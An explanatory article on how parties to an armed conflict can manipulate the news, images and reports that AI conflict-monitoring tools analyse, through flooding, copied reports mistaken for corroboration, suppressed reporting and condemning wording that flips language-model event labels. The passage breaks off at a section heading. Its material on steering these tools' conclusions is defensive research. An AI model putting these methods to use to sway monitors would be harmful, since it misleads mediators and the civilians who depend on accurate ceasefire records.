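# How parties to a conflict manipulate the evidence that AI monitoring tools analyse

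## How AI tools turn reports and images into an account of a conflict

Governments, mediators, aid agencies and researchers follow most armed conflicts from a distance, through news reports, social media posts, video, satellite images and sensor readings. There is far more of this than their staff can review. A conflict-monitoring tool is software that turns this material into event records, maps, summaries, alerts or forecasts. *Socio-political Events of Conflict and Unrest* (Olsen, Simon and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to programs of the late 1980s that extracted events from news feeds. Many current tools use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

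The parties to a conflict produce or influence much of the material these tools analyse. The Global Observatory's *Adapting Peacemaking to Conflict in the Digital Age* reports that AI-generated fakes, including fabricated footage of bombings, have spread during Sudan's civil war as both sides try to divide the country and mobilise supporters. Input manipulation means changing a tool's conclusions by shaping the material it analyses, without access to the tool.

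In an invented example, parties A and B have agreed a ceasefire. A local news site then reports that A has shelled a village on B's side of the line. A ceasefire monitor has to judge whether A did it, but cannot reach the village for some days.

### From article to event record

An AI tool first has to find reports, and projects differ a lot in how widely they search. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish university project, counts deaths in organised violence. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) lists the project's search terms for newswire stories: "wounded", plus any word that begins with "kill", "injur", "massacre" or a few similar stems. Staff then add local media, reports from aid and human rights groups, and posts on X and Telegram. GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone, collects far more material and sorts it by machine.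 In 2019 the ONS, the UK's statistics office, described GDELT as updating every 15 minutes and translating 65 languages in real time.

Some projects use a trained filter to screen search results before people read them. Olsen and colleagues describe one for a database of mass protest in autocracies. It halved the human coders' workload but discarded 10% of the relevant articles.

One shelling can produce dozens of articles, so the tool next has to remove duplicates. GDELT Cloud, a commercial service separate from GDELT, runs its own AI on GDELT's stream of articles. Its *Methodology* describes how the software groups each day's articles into "stories", derives events from them, and then compares events from the same day and adjacent days. If the actors, act and occasion match, the software counts the events as one incident, but it keeps a retaliation or later investigation separate. It judges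 only the pairs it has picked out as possible duplicates. Other events keep their own entries, so if the software misses a match, it counts one shelling twice.

The next step is to extract event data, which are structured records of who did what to whom, where and when. *Measurement of event data from text* (2025), by political scientists at the University of Texas at Dallas, uses the example "Militants attacked U.S. soldiers in Syria". The militants are the source, the soldiers the target, "attacked" the action and Syria the place. Early programs identified these elements by matching words against hand-built lists of actors and verbs, and one looked only at the first sentence of each article. Newer systems use language models, which handle varied phrasing better.

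UCDP's coders then give the event coordinates. Because articles often name only a district, the coders also grade how precisely they know each location, from 1 (exact place known) through 2 (within 25 km of a known point) to 6 (only the country known), with 7 for international waters and airspace. When they know only the district, they typically put the event at its centre. If a map leaves out the grade, readers can't tell whether a dot marks the exact place of a shelling or only the centre of the district where it happened.

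Classification assigns each event a type from a fixed list, and small differences in wording can change the type. GDELT Cloud's *Event Taxonomy* puts "X bombed Y" under conflict and "X threatened to bomb Y" under politics, because a threat is a speech act. The type then determines the score. On the Goldstein scale, which GDELT uses to rate how much a type of event is expected to stabilise or destabilise a country, a military attack gets −10 whatever its size. ONS points out that protests by 10 people and by 10,000 get the same score.

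Aggregation adds the records up by place and period. Volume can enter at this step in ways that a user may not notice. ConflictForecast, a public forecasting site, sorts the words of news stories into 15 topics and tracks each topic's share of the news about a country. Mueller, Rauh and Seimon (2024), in *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics*, give the formula for smoothing that share over time:

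smoothed share = Σ (0.8ᵃ × w × x) ÷ Σ (0.8ᵃ × w)

Here *a* is the age of a month's news in months, *w* is the amount of text in that month, and *x* is the topic's share of that text. News loses a fifth of its weight with each month that passes, and a month with more text counts for more. Suppose a topic has long made up 10% of a steady flow of news, then jumps to 40% for one month. The smoothed share rises to 16% if the amount of text stays the same that month, and to about 23% if it triples.

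In the last step, the tool outputs a record of the event. A sample record from GDELT Cloud lists shelling by Russian forces at Lymanivka in Ukraine's Kharkiv region, with one death, a link to a Ukrainian news article and a confidence of 0.84. GDELT Cloud's *Conflict Data* defines this number as the AI's confidence in its own coding, which is lower where sources are ambiguous or indirect. A reader could easily mistake it for an 84% chance that the shelling happened, but a clear article about an event that never took place could also score very well.

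Images and sensor readings go through similar steps. Someone collects the file, and software or an analyst identifies a crater or a vehicle. The next step is geolocation, which means working out where a picture was taken by matching visible features to maps or earlier images. Event databases still make little use of this material. Olsen and colleagues describe UCDP's use of pictures and videos from social media as uncommon. GDELT Cloud uses ships' position broadcasts (AIS) to count passages through 11 straits and canals and to identify periods when a ship stops transmitting.

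### Four kinds of tool, and where people check them

Fully automated event data come out fastest. During one week in July 2026, GDELT Cloud took a median of 38 minutes to code an event after an article became available. Customers can save a search and have the service check it hourly. At that speed, the customer is probably the first person to compare a record with its article, if anyone does. GDELT Cloud advises users to treat its output as "analytical signal, not ground truth" and to seek other sources before reaching an important conclusion. Olsen and colleagues describe a general trade-off between quantity and accuracy. For GDELT, *Research on the Development and Application of the GDELT Event Database* puts the accuracy of key fields at about 55%.

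In human-coded event data, people read the reports before anything enters the database. UCDP's coders are full-time staff who often follow the same countries for years. They go through the month's news once to find candidate events, then again with more specialised sources to settle unclear ones. More than 50 automatic tests then look for inconsistencies, but only a person can change an entry. The Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project (ACLED) covers protests and troop movements as well as killings, and ACLED (2023) describes a weekly cycle with three rounds of human review. ACLED says it records more than 375,000 events a year from over 5,000 sources. Its users include the United Nations, the World Bank and news organisations. Its coding is no longer entirely human, since it now generates tags by machine for attacks on civilian infrastructure in Ukraine.

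*From newswire to nexus* (Croicu and von der Maase, 2025) describes conflict forecasting as a two-step process in which organisations such as UCDP and ACLED code past events by hand and forecasters then build models on the resulting data. The best-known forecasting system is VIEWS, run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. It combines data on past violence, economies, climate, geography and political institutions to make monthly predictions of deaths from 1 to 36 months ahead (PRIO, *VIEWS*). For 2026, PRIO (2025) published central estimates of 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine and 4,300 in Sudan. The figure for Sudan had more than doubled within a month. Håvard Hegre, who leads the project, called the forecasts "best-estimate scenarios, not certainties".

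ConflictForecast uses both coded deaths and raw news text, so a false report can enter it in two ways. A UCDP coder may reject the report before it affects the count of deaths, but the news text goes from the archive into the topic model without a coder checking it. The two routes also share a source, because UCDP's coders and ConflictForecast both use BBC Monitoring, which translates local media from around the world. It supplied about 3.6 million of the roughly 5.1 million articles that Mueller and colleagues list by source. They publish one model that uses only the news and another that adds the history of violence. The news-only model reacts much more strongly to a change in coverage, so it is easier to mislead but would also detect a real change sooner.

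The newest kind of tool is the language-model assistant, which writes summaries of documents or event records and answers analysts' questions about them in ordinary language. The clearest case of routine use is HDX Signals, a humanitarian alert service. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *How is AI used in HDX Signals* describes how the service passes public text to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which writes headlines and a situation summary for each alert. GDELT Cloud also offers its records to Claude and ChatGPT through a tool they can call. There, one model codes the article and another summarises the coded record, so an analyst who reads only the summary is two machine steps away from the reporter's text.

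Most of the policymakers who responded to a survey for a European Union workshop in March 2025 used quantitative data regularly. However, *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) reports that their adoption of AI tools "remains low", for reasons that included poor access, lack of training and doubts about the data. That finding may well be out of date, because the tools are still developing. GDELT Cloud's continuous record, for example, begins only in March 2026, and its conflict coding is still labelled "beta".

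The established event datasets and forecasts, by contrast, are regular products. ACLED's *CAST methodology* describes weekly predictions for the next six four-week periods, and ESCWA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a version of VIEWS for a United Nations regional commission. Mediators have made less use of AI. Dialogue Action's *AI & Peacebuilding* (2025), which grew out of discussions with mediators, officials and technology companies, names ceasefire monitoring as a task that AI could support and calls for pilot projects. In the invented case, it would therefore be well within common practice for the monitor to base the daily briefing on ACLED data, but slightly ahead of it to have a language model write the briefing.

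### Error, uneven reporting and manipulation

Suppose the monitor's map shows ten ceasefire violations by A this month and two by B, but both sides actually broke the ceasefire about equally often. At least three things could have produced that map.

An AI tool may misread honest articles. *Measurement of event data from text* gives the example of a prime minister who "attacked his opponent in the debate", which a model may classify as physical violence. Names also cause errors, because people change roles and one group may go by several names. Machine translation loses more meaning in languages with little digital text. Errors like these can lead the tool to attribute a shelling by party B to party A without anyone intending it.

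Reporters may also all be on one side. If they can work in B's territory but not in A's, they will write about the shells that land near them, which are A's. Högbladh warns that the quality and quantity of news vary greatly between periods and regions, partly because news agencies move their field offices and budgets. GDELT Cloud acknowledges that its sources lean towards English-language and globally indexed outlets. Sensor coverage can be uneven too. The service tracks ships through receivers on the shore, and there are few of these around the Persian Gulf. It therefore detects effectively no passages through the Strait of Hormuz, which a user could mistake for a lack of traffic.

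The remaining possibility is that B planted some of the reports. The map looks the same in all three cases, but the error enters at a different stage in each, which helps the monitor tell them apart. Misreading occurs when the article is turned into a record, so the monitor can find it by reading the article. Uneven reporting affects which events get an article, and the monitor can roughly estimate its extent by counting the outlets working on each side. Manipulation makes the article itself misrepresent events. The record matches the article perfectly, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the manipulation and makes the monitor more confident in the record.

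Standard accuracy scores share that weakness. Researchers test an extraction system by comparing its output with the "ground truth", which *Measurement of event data from text* at one point defines as the event as described in the text. Under that definition, a system that correctly extracts a fabricated massacre from a report has made no mistake, so a good accuracy score is little evidence that the output is free of manipulation.

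The categories overlap, because a party that cuts the network or keeps journalists out leaves a gap that looks like ordinary uneven reporting but may be deliberate. The Global Observatory mentions internet shutdowns as a tactic of war, as in Ethiopia's Tigray region. Mueller and colleagues concede that censorship biases their news data, but they cite earlier work in which the bias caused no obvious failure in predicting new outbreaks of violence.

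### What an outside party can reach

Party B could frame Party A by publishing articles, posting video, briefing journalists, staging an incident or switching off a ship's transmitter, none of which requires breaking into anything. A party with its own news agency has a further advantage, because BBC Monitoring may translate the agency's stories and so bring them into datasets that would never include an unknown website.

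B can also learn a good deal about how its material will be processed. UCDP publishes its search terms and coding rules, Mueller and colleagues name their five news sources, and GDELT Cloud publishes its event categories and scoring formulas. Researchers need this information to judge the data, but a careful propagandist can also use it to learn which words get an article selected for analysis.

B usually cannot inspect or alter the tools themselves. GDELT Cloud keeps secret how it groups articles, identifies actors and merges records. Outsiders also cannot normally change a tool's code or its model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. One partial exception is the experimental forecaster that Croicu and von der Maase built on Mistral 7B, a language model that anyone can download. An outsider could study that base model, but could not change the copy that the researchers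 retrained.

Fast public output also partly makes up for what the outsider cannot see. If a service turns articles into events within the hour, B can publish a story, check the resulting record and adjust the next story. The same trial and error would take much longer with UCDP, which updates monthly and uses human readers.

### Weighing one report

The monitor still has to decide what to believe about the village. The usual method starts from a prior, an estimate made before the new evidence arrives. If A shelled a village on one in five comparable days in this ceasefire, the prior odds of shelling are 1 to 4, meaning one day with shelling for every four without. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of both, which here is 1/5, or 20%.

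Now comes the report. Its likelihood ratio is how much more probable such a report is if A did shell the village than if A did not. Suppose that local outlets carry a report like this on 60% of days with shelling and, through rumour or confusion, on 20% of days without. The ratio is 60 divided by 20, which is 3. The rule for combining the two is a single multiplication:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

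The odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4, and 3 divided by 7 is about 43%.

Counting days gives the same answer. Out of 100 comparable days, A shells on 20, and a report appears on 12 of them. A report also appears on 16 of the 80 days without shelling. A monitor therefore sees a report on 28 days, and A actually shelled on 12 of those, or 43%. The report more than doubles the probability of shelling, from 20%, but it is still more likely that A did not shell.

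The calculation assumes that the report is independent, meaning that its claim was not taken from a report the monitor has already counted, and that the 20% rate of false reports holds. If B learns to place convincing stories at will, and false reports start to appear on 60% of quiet days as well, the likelihood ratio falls to 1. The odds then stay at 1 to 4 however convincing the story is, and a monitor who keeps using the old ratio of 3 will overestimate the chance of shelling every time B publishes.

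## How repeated reports become false events or false confirmation

By evening, four more outlets carry the story that A shelled the village. The extra articles can mislead a monitoring tool in two ways. It may count five shellings, which makes A look like a habitual violator. Or it may correctly record one shelling but treat the five articles as independent confirmations, which leads it to overstate the likelihood that the shelling happened.

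A party to the conflict can cause either error by flooding, which means publishing many coordinated copies or variants of a claim to make it look frequent or widely confirmed. But tools also miscount when nobody is trying to mislead them, and the evidence for that is much better than for deliberate flooding.

### One event, many records

In April 2014 the armed group Boko Haram kidnapped 276 schoolgirls from Chibok, a town in north-east Nigeria. The next month FiveThirtyEight, an American data-journalism site, used GDELT to argue that kidnappings in Nigeria were rising fast. It counted 2,285 kidnappings in the first four months of the year, including 151 on the day of the Chibok abduction. OpenNews' *GDELT and the Problem of Decontextualized Data* explains that the 151 records were news reports, and that the abduction happened only once. The upward trend was also unreliable, because GDELT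 had been collecting more and more news over the years, so almost any kind of event would have seemed to become more common.

In a correction reproduced by Salon, FiveThirtyEight conceded that GDELT is "a repository of media reports, not discrete events". It added that GDELT tries to remove duplicates but sometimes fails because reports conflict. Reports from Chibok put the number of kidnapped girls at more than 100, then 200, about 130, 234 and finally 276. Those differences came from honest confusion, but a party to a conflict could deliberately vary the death toll or the village's name to get one claim counted several times.

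GDELT also placed the kidnapping at the centre of Nigeria when a report named no place, creating a false hotspot in Kaduna state.

GDELT can also turn one article into many records, because it creates a separate row for each pair of actors and each type of event. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) calls it essential to remove repeated web addresses before using GDELT to measure how much coverage a conflict gets. Counting events is harder. In *Global Database of Event, Language and Tone*, a set of lecture slides from a US military college, Joshi shows a Kashmir Times article that produced 29 rows. Merging all the rows with the same address left one event, which combined quite different things the article described. Merging only the rows that also shared a date, a place and a broad event type left ten events.

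Joshi wanted to count protests in India. For 2016, GDELT recorded 59,422, ACLED 9,600 and ICEWS 8,500. ICEWS, the International Crisis Early Warning System, was an automated event dataset maintained by the defence company Lockheed Martin. Duplicates probably don't explain the whole gap, since GDELT uses more sources and misclassifies other stories as protests.

Joshi then tried stricter merging on the protest records for 2020. For Ukraine, merging records with the same actors, place, type and date cut the total from 2,079 to 962. Ignoring the date cut it to 671, but that rule would also merge two real protests if the same group held them in the same square months apart. Anyone counting ceasefire violations faces the same choice. If A really shells the same village twice in a week, an aggressive rule for removing duplicates will hide one of the attacks.

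Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016, *Science*) tested on a much larger scale whether such records refer to real events. They took the 431,549 records that GDELT had classed as protests up to July 2014 and retrieved the text behind the 344,481 that still had a valid link. They filtered the texts by keyword and date, removed duplicates, and used a trained classifier to separate actual protests from planned ones and from stories about something else. Only 21% of the valid links led to an actual protest. The other 79% includes misread articles and new reports of old events as well as duplicates, though people sometimes quote the figure as if it were all duplicates.

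ICEWS did much better. About 80% of its records that passed the keyword filter were protests, and fewer than 20% were duplicates. But neither system closely matched a hand-coded record of protests in Latin America. The correlation with daily counts, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship, was 0.22 for GDELT and 0.23 for ICEWS. It improved during large surges, such as the Venezuelan protests of early 2014, and when the researchers compared weeks or months instead of days. Such data is therefore weakest for a monitor who asks what happened in one village on one day. *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories* (Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues, 2022) cites two other comparisons with higher correlations, 0.80 and 0.84, one of them for Egypt during a period of mass protest.

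According to Wang and colleagues, the designers of GDELT and ICEWS did not set out to remove duplicates, and users sometimes took repeated records as a sign that an event was important. That inference is reasonable when independent editors decide what to cover, but it fails when one party can publish as many articles as it likes.

### How well current systems group reports

Those results describe software from more than a decade ago. A newer audit of GDELT, *Research on the Development and Application of the GDELT Event Database*, examined records of events in the United States on 48 days in 2021 and found redundancy of up to 20%. It counted records as duplicates only if they had the same participants, type and place and fell within 24 hours of each other. This method missed duplicates that differed on any of these points, so the true figure is probably higher.

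Outsiders can't easily find out why duplicates get through, because GDELT's processing software is still not public (Klimin, 2026, *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records*). They can go back to the articles, but these disappear. In October 2026 Klimin tried to retrieve 577,221 English-language articles that GDELT had processed between 2020 and 2025, and kept about a third after discarding failed downloads, unusable pages and near-copies.

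Many users of GDELT's data skip the cleaning altogether. Hoffmann and colleagues name European Union bodies, news outlets and financial companies among them. Hoffmann's team extracted 379,747 supposed protests in six European countries and found a high number of false ones when they inspected samples.

Language models should be better than older software at recognising that two differently worded articles describe the same attack. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on documents from the Global Terrorism Database. Experts had sorted 500 documents from February 2022 into 371 sets, one for each event. The best automated method used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to split news digests into separate stories and then to judge, pair by pair, whether two texts described the same event. It reproduced 203 of the sets exactly, while the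 database's existing method, which compares the words in each document, reproduced 12.

Another method in the same test converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped texts with similar numbers. About 89% of its groupings were correct, but it found only 51% of the documents that belonged together. It would therefore rarely merge two attacks into one, but would often split one attack into several. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so I would not treat its score as a limit on current systems, though Gu and colleagues did not find that larger models performed significantly better.

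Any automated method also needs a threshold for counting two reports as duplicates. *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets* (2025), a study of conflict news from Colombia, trained a duplicate classifier on 2,245 articles and set its cutoff so that the overall share of duplicates came close to the share found by hand. The study merged a group of articles only when every article matched every other. This rule stops a chain of loosely similar stories from joining two separate events, but someone who rewrites one copy enough to break a single match could leave an extra event in the data.

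Datasets coded by people are safer. ACLED's roughly 200 researchers know the region and language they work on. *LEMONADE* (2025) describes an internal check of 1,265 randomly selected ACLED events, in which five had the wrong event type and fewer than 1% of all labels were wrong. But the reviewers compared the events with ACLED's codebook, so a false report that was coded correctly would pass, as it would in accuracy tests of software.

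### Copies mistaken for corroboration

Suppose the tool groups the five articles correctly and shows the monitor one shelling with five sources. Corroboration is support for a claim from sources that did not obtain it from one another. If all five outlets sent their own reporters, each article has the likelihood ratio of 3 from the earlier example, and the monitor multiplies the odds by 3 five times:

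new odds = 1/4 × 3⁵ = 243/4

| Reports treated as independent | Odds that A shelled the village | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| 2 | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| 3 | 27 to 4 | 87% |
| 4 | 81 to 4 | 95% |
| 5 | 243 to 4 | 98.4% |

The probability rises so fast because independent outlets rarely make the same mistake on the same day. Each carries a false report on 20% of quiet days, so all five would carry one on only one quiet day in 3,125 (0.2⁵).

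If one site wrote the story and the other four copied it automatically, all five are wrong whenever the first is, which happens on one quiet day in five. The copies then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability of a shelling stays at 43%. A monitor who misses the copying will be almost certain that a shelling happened, when it probably didn't. B can cause this error without better evidence by publishing the story in four more places.

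Real reprints often fall somewhere in between, because editors may check a story before running it. If a second outlet reprints 90% of true stories and 60% of false ones, its reprint has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. That raises the odds that the story is true from 3:4 (43%) to 9:8 (53%). The reprint is some evidence for the story, but much weaker evidence than an account from a second reporter in the village.

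Some methods for cleaning event data make this problem worse. Hoffmann and colleagues describe researchers who keep only GDELT events reported by a minimum number of sources. This rule removes many accidental errors, because a misread sentence usually appears in only one article. But it can also discard a true report from the only journalist in a remote district while keeping a claim that B has placed on five sites.

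Language models can make a similar mistake when they summarise conflicting documents. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly downloadable models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the nationality of an invented person, and attributed each table to an invented source. They then measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer. The models generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts.

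The researchers then set a government source against social media and repeated the social media claim in different ways:

- When two different accounts each supplied an identical table, all the models switched to the social media claim. The average shift was about 34 percentage points.
- When the same account's table appeared twice, the shift was still about 30 points, although there was no new source.
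- When a single table named both accounts, the shift was only about 6 points, and the models stayed with the government.

The models were therefore responding mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources. Under the odds rule, a second copy of the same account should have changed nothing. An assistant with this bias that read B's claim in five articles and A's denial in one could lean towards B, even if the denial came from the better source.

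Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition, which helped but usually didn't restore the original ranking of sources. Retraining one small model, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. The experiment differs from real monitoring work because the models had to pick an answer without reasoning step by step, the facts were invented, and none of the models was among the strongest available in 2026. It shows that the weakness exists in these models, but doesn't provide an error rate for a current assistant writing a ceasefire briefing.

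### Attempts to flood apps, comment sections and fact-checkers

The clearest wartime case comes from Ukraine, where the security services asked citizens to report Russian troops through Telegram after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In Business Insider's *Ukrainian Citizens Are Using a Bot to Help Spot Russian Troops*, Slava Banik, an official at Ukraine's digital ministry, said that Russian bots often flooded an early version of the reporting service with disinformation and that checking reports took a long time.

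The ministry's replacement, E-Enemy (eVorog), made users log in through Diia, the state app that holds their identity documents. AppleInsider reported that the minister in charge, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the login was there so that saboteurs could not "spam fake photos or videos". Business Insider reported that more than 260,000 people used the service in roughly its first month.

A login makes it harder to flood the chatbot with false reports, because each false witness needs a Ukrainian identity. Honest witnesses can still repeat one another, so the chatbot also asks whether the user is the primary source. A bar owner in Kyiv told Business Insider about passing on a neighbour's sighting of possible Russian drones and marking it as second-hand. If the neighbour had also sent a report, and the bar owner's hadn't been marked as second-hand, one sighting would have looked like two.

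The evidence that Russia flooded the early chatbot with false reports comes from Ukrainian officials who were explaining why their new system was better. They say the false reports slowed checking, but they don't say how many arrived or identify one that misdirected troops or changed a map. In Ukrinform's *Ukrainians actively helping Army via enemy spotting chatbot*, Fedorov still credited the login in 2025 with keeping out Russian hoaxes, but again gave no figures. A crisis map that accepts anonymous reports from the public would have the same weakness as the early chatbot, and probably fewer staff to check them.

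Operators of fake accounts also try to make opinions look widely shared in ordinary online discussion. DFRLab's *How inauthentic accounts exploit Telegram comments to spread anti-Ukrainian narratives* (2024) describes coordinated comments in Russian and Ukrainian that give an illusion of widespread support. The Moscow Times (2025) found bots posing as Ukrainians who welcome Russian occupation. One posted in favour of a referendum in Kharkiv, and another's reply expressed hope for one in Odesa. A tool that sampled these comments to estimate local opinion could count each bot as a resident. Neither investigation tested a tool, so the effect on monitoring is unknown. Much bulk publishing on websites, including by the Pravda network of pro-Russian sites, likewise has an unknown effect on event counts.

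In June 2024 *Operation Overload*, a report by the Finnish company CheckFirst, reported that a pro-Russian campaign had sent emails and social media messages to more than 800 organisations, many of them news outlets, urging them to verify dubious claims. The campaign had fabricated the videos, screenshots and pictures of graffiti itself. CheckFirst concluded that the senders wanted to waste journalists' time, or to spread the claims further by getting fact-checkers to publish rebuttals. A later report from CheckFirst and the research group Reset Tech counted over 700 more emails from the campaign and nearly 600 pieces of false content since September 2024.

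Fabricated requests to fact-checkers could affect a conflict-monitoring tool in two ways. They leave fact-checkers less time to check real claims, such as a report of a shelling. They can also prompt rebuttals, and a tool that measures topics by the words in the news may count a rebuttal of an alleged attack as more coverage of violence.

Both effects are plausible, but the available accounts don't show either one. SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* interviewed fact-checkers in Croatia, Montenegro and Serbia. Some had taken the first emails for genuine enquiries. They soon noticed the repetitive wording, warned each other and learned to ignore the messages. A Montenegrin fact-checker complained of wasted time but said the emails had not disrupted the newsroom as a whole. EU DisinfoLab described the operation as reaching record numbers on every measure, including content and targets,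 but those measures count what the campaign sent and are a poor guide to its effects.

### Keeping events out of the news

A party can also distort the count by preventing reports. If it shells a village and no outlet finds out, a tool that relies on news has nothing to record. Clones of a reporting app might have a similar effect. The Poltava regional administration (2025) warned of six copies of the eVorog chatbot outside official control. A resident who reports troops to one of them may believe that the army has the information when it doesn't.

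Measuring missing reports requires a second record that doesn't depend on journalists. *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2016) used a US military dataset that covered almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan. It found that mobile phone coverage was a robust predictor of which attacks also appeared in the international news. Attacks in places without a signal were more likely to go unreported.

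This changed the answer to whether mobile phones increase violence, which political scientists were debating at the time. Areas with mobile coverage had more attacks in the news-based data, but the effect disappeared in the military data. Phones had made violence easier to report, and researchers using only the news could have mistaken that for more violence.

It is less clear how far the finding extends to other wars. Weidmann expected the bias to shrink for severe attacks, because an attack that kills 20 people makes the news with or without a phone signal. Data from Africa fitted that pattern and cast doubt on an earlier study by Pierskalla and Hollenbach. Their reply, *A Re-Assessment of Reporting Bias in Event-Based Violence Data*, found no strong evidence that reporting bias explained their whole result, though it could still explain part of it. *Communication Technology and Reports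 on Political Violence* found only a very small effect in Africa from 2008 to 2010. But it measured how precisely reports dated an event, so it could not detect attacks that nobody reported.

Weidmann studied where the phone signal happened to reach, so these findings don't show a party deliberately hiding attacks. They do suggest that a party could hide some attacks by cutting the signal. This would work best for small incidents, and most ceasefire violations are small.

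In the ceasefire example, A shells the village on 20 of 100 comparable days, and no report appears on 8 of those. No report appears on 64 of the 80 quiet days. On a day without reports, the chance that A shelled the village is therefore 8 out of 72, or 11%, down from the prior of 20%. If A cuts the phone network and reports of every kind become a tenth as common, a lack of reports is almost no evidence that the day was quiet, and the probability should stay at about 19%. A monitor who doesn't know about the shutdown will still use 11%, and a map that plots only reported events will show no shelling.

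Governments also decide what to admit. In *Strategic Reporting*, Gibilisco and Steinberg model a government that has killed civilians and must choose whether to disclose it. The government knows that disclosure may reduce its public support, but also that an aid or human rights group might investigate anyway. Official figures then depend partly on whether the government expects an investigation.

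Adding local sources can recover some of the missing events. Demarest and Langer (2019), in *How Events Enter (or Not) Data Sets*, cite studies of Nigeria and Pakistan in which national newspapers recorded more incidents than international sources, and one of Indonesia in which district papers recorded more than provincial ones. They also warn that local owners or the state may control those papers, and that researchers have done little systematic work on how much this affects the data. In the village, A or B may find the outlet closest to the shelling the easiest to silence.

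## How wording and hidden instructions change what a model concludes

A report can mislead a monitoring tool even when the tool counts it correctly, because the tool must also classify the event it describes. Suppose a week after the shelling, A's soldiers enter the same village and exchange fire with B's fighters, and three people die. B's news agency reports all of this accurately, adding only that the raid was "unprovoked" and that A used excessive force.

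ACLED would class an exchange of fire between two armed forces as a battle, but a language model that gives too much weight to the agency's adjectives may class it as violence against civilians. The place, date, forces and death toll in the record are correct, so a monitor who checks them against other accounts will not notice the misclassification.

### Why the label matters for blame

Recording an event as a battle between two armed sides doesn't assign blame, but recording it as violence against civilians implies a perpetrator. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, tie the two labels to the principle of distinction in international humanitarian law, which permits attacks on combatants and prohibits attacks aimed at civilians. The labels match the law only loosely, since soldiers can commit crimes during a battle. But many readers of a ceasefire map will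 probably take the label as a verdict on who broke the rules.

Muki and Owolabi use the term false legitimation for labelling an attack on civilians as a battle, and false illegitimation for labelling a battle as an attack on civilians. In a conflict between A and B, B would like tools to label A's battles as attacks on civilians and B's own attacks on civilians as battles.

Some events are hard to classify even when nobody has manipulated the evidence. In September 2022, Cameroonian soldiers in Besali killed a man they had mistaken for a separatist. ACLED recorded the killing as violence against civilians, but two of the six models in Muki and Owolabi's study classified it as a "battle". Three of the six models also labelled an incident a "battle" when soldiers killed three former separatists in Balikumbat, and one of those models had been trained on ACLED's own data.

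### Loaded wording in Nigeria and Cameroon

Muki and Owolabi took 1,000 ACLED events from 2020 to 2024 for each country, split equally between state forces and non-state groups. They gave the models ACLED's short description of each event and asked for one of six labels. Four of the models, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Mistral and OLMo 2, were small general-purpose models that anyone can download, with 3 to 7 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model). The researchers built the other two, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, by training existing models on 81,104 ACLED records of conflict in Africa.

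On the original descriptions, the general models agreed with ACLED on 65% to 79% of the Nigerian events and 62% to 70% of the Cameroonian ones. The adapted models reached about 97% and 95%. Gemma labelled 62 of 339 Cameroonian battles (18%) as violence against civilians and never made the opposite mistake. Llama did the same with 35 battles. A tool built on Gemma could therefore wrongly blame A for attacking civilians even if B did nothing to manipulate it, although it would make the same mistake about B's battles. Mistral and OLMo showed almost no such bias on the Nigerian events.

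A common and easy remedy is to put some labelled examples in the model's instructions. This had mixed results in Cameroon. With five examples of each label, Llama's false illegitimation and false legitimation rates were almost equal. OLMo got worse, with its false illegitimation rate exceeding its false legitimation rate by 1.6 percentage points with three examples and by 10.4 points with five.

The researchers then changed the wording of some descriptions and measured the flip rate, the share of labels that changed as a result. Because even a trivial edit may change a model's answer, they also made neutral edits for comparison, such as replacing "said" with "stated" or Monday with Tuesday. In Nigeria, neutral edits changed 4.4% of labels, while adding "unprovoked" changed 21.1% and adding "using excessive force" changed 19.3%.

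The same phrases had much less effect in Cameroon. "Unprovoked" changed 16.7% of labels and "using excessive force" changed 14.9%, but neutral edits changed 12.2%, so chance could easily explain the differences.

All those figures pool the six models. The next table separates them and combines all the phrases that condemn an actor's conduct.

| Model | Nigeria, condemning phrase | Nigeria, neutral edit | Cameroon, condemning phrase | Cameroon, neutral edit |
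|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 18.4% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Llama | 23.7% | 10.5% | 17.5% | 26.7% |
| Mistral | 26.3% | 0% | 32.5% | 13.3% |
| OLMo | 34.2% | 5.3% | 37.5% | 13.3% |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 10.5% | 5.3% | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| AfroConfliBERT | 7.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The difference from neutral edits in how often labels changed was statistically significant only for Mistral and OLMo in Nigeria. In Cameroon, Llama changed its label more often after trivial edits than after condemning ones, which suggests general instability more than sensitivity to blame. Muki and Owolabi describe the adapted models as having near-zero flip rates. This is true of AfroConfliBERT in Cameroon, where none of the eight kinds of edit changed a label, but less accurate for Nigeria, where condemning phrases still changed 8% to 11% of the adapted models' labels.

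Phrases that excuse an actor, such as a claim of self-defence, had no significant effect on any model. Attributing the report to state media also changed few labels in Nigeria. B would probably influence these models more by condemning A than by excusing itself, though the researchers tested excusing phrases only 20 times per model in each country.

### How much weight the flip rates can bear

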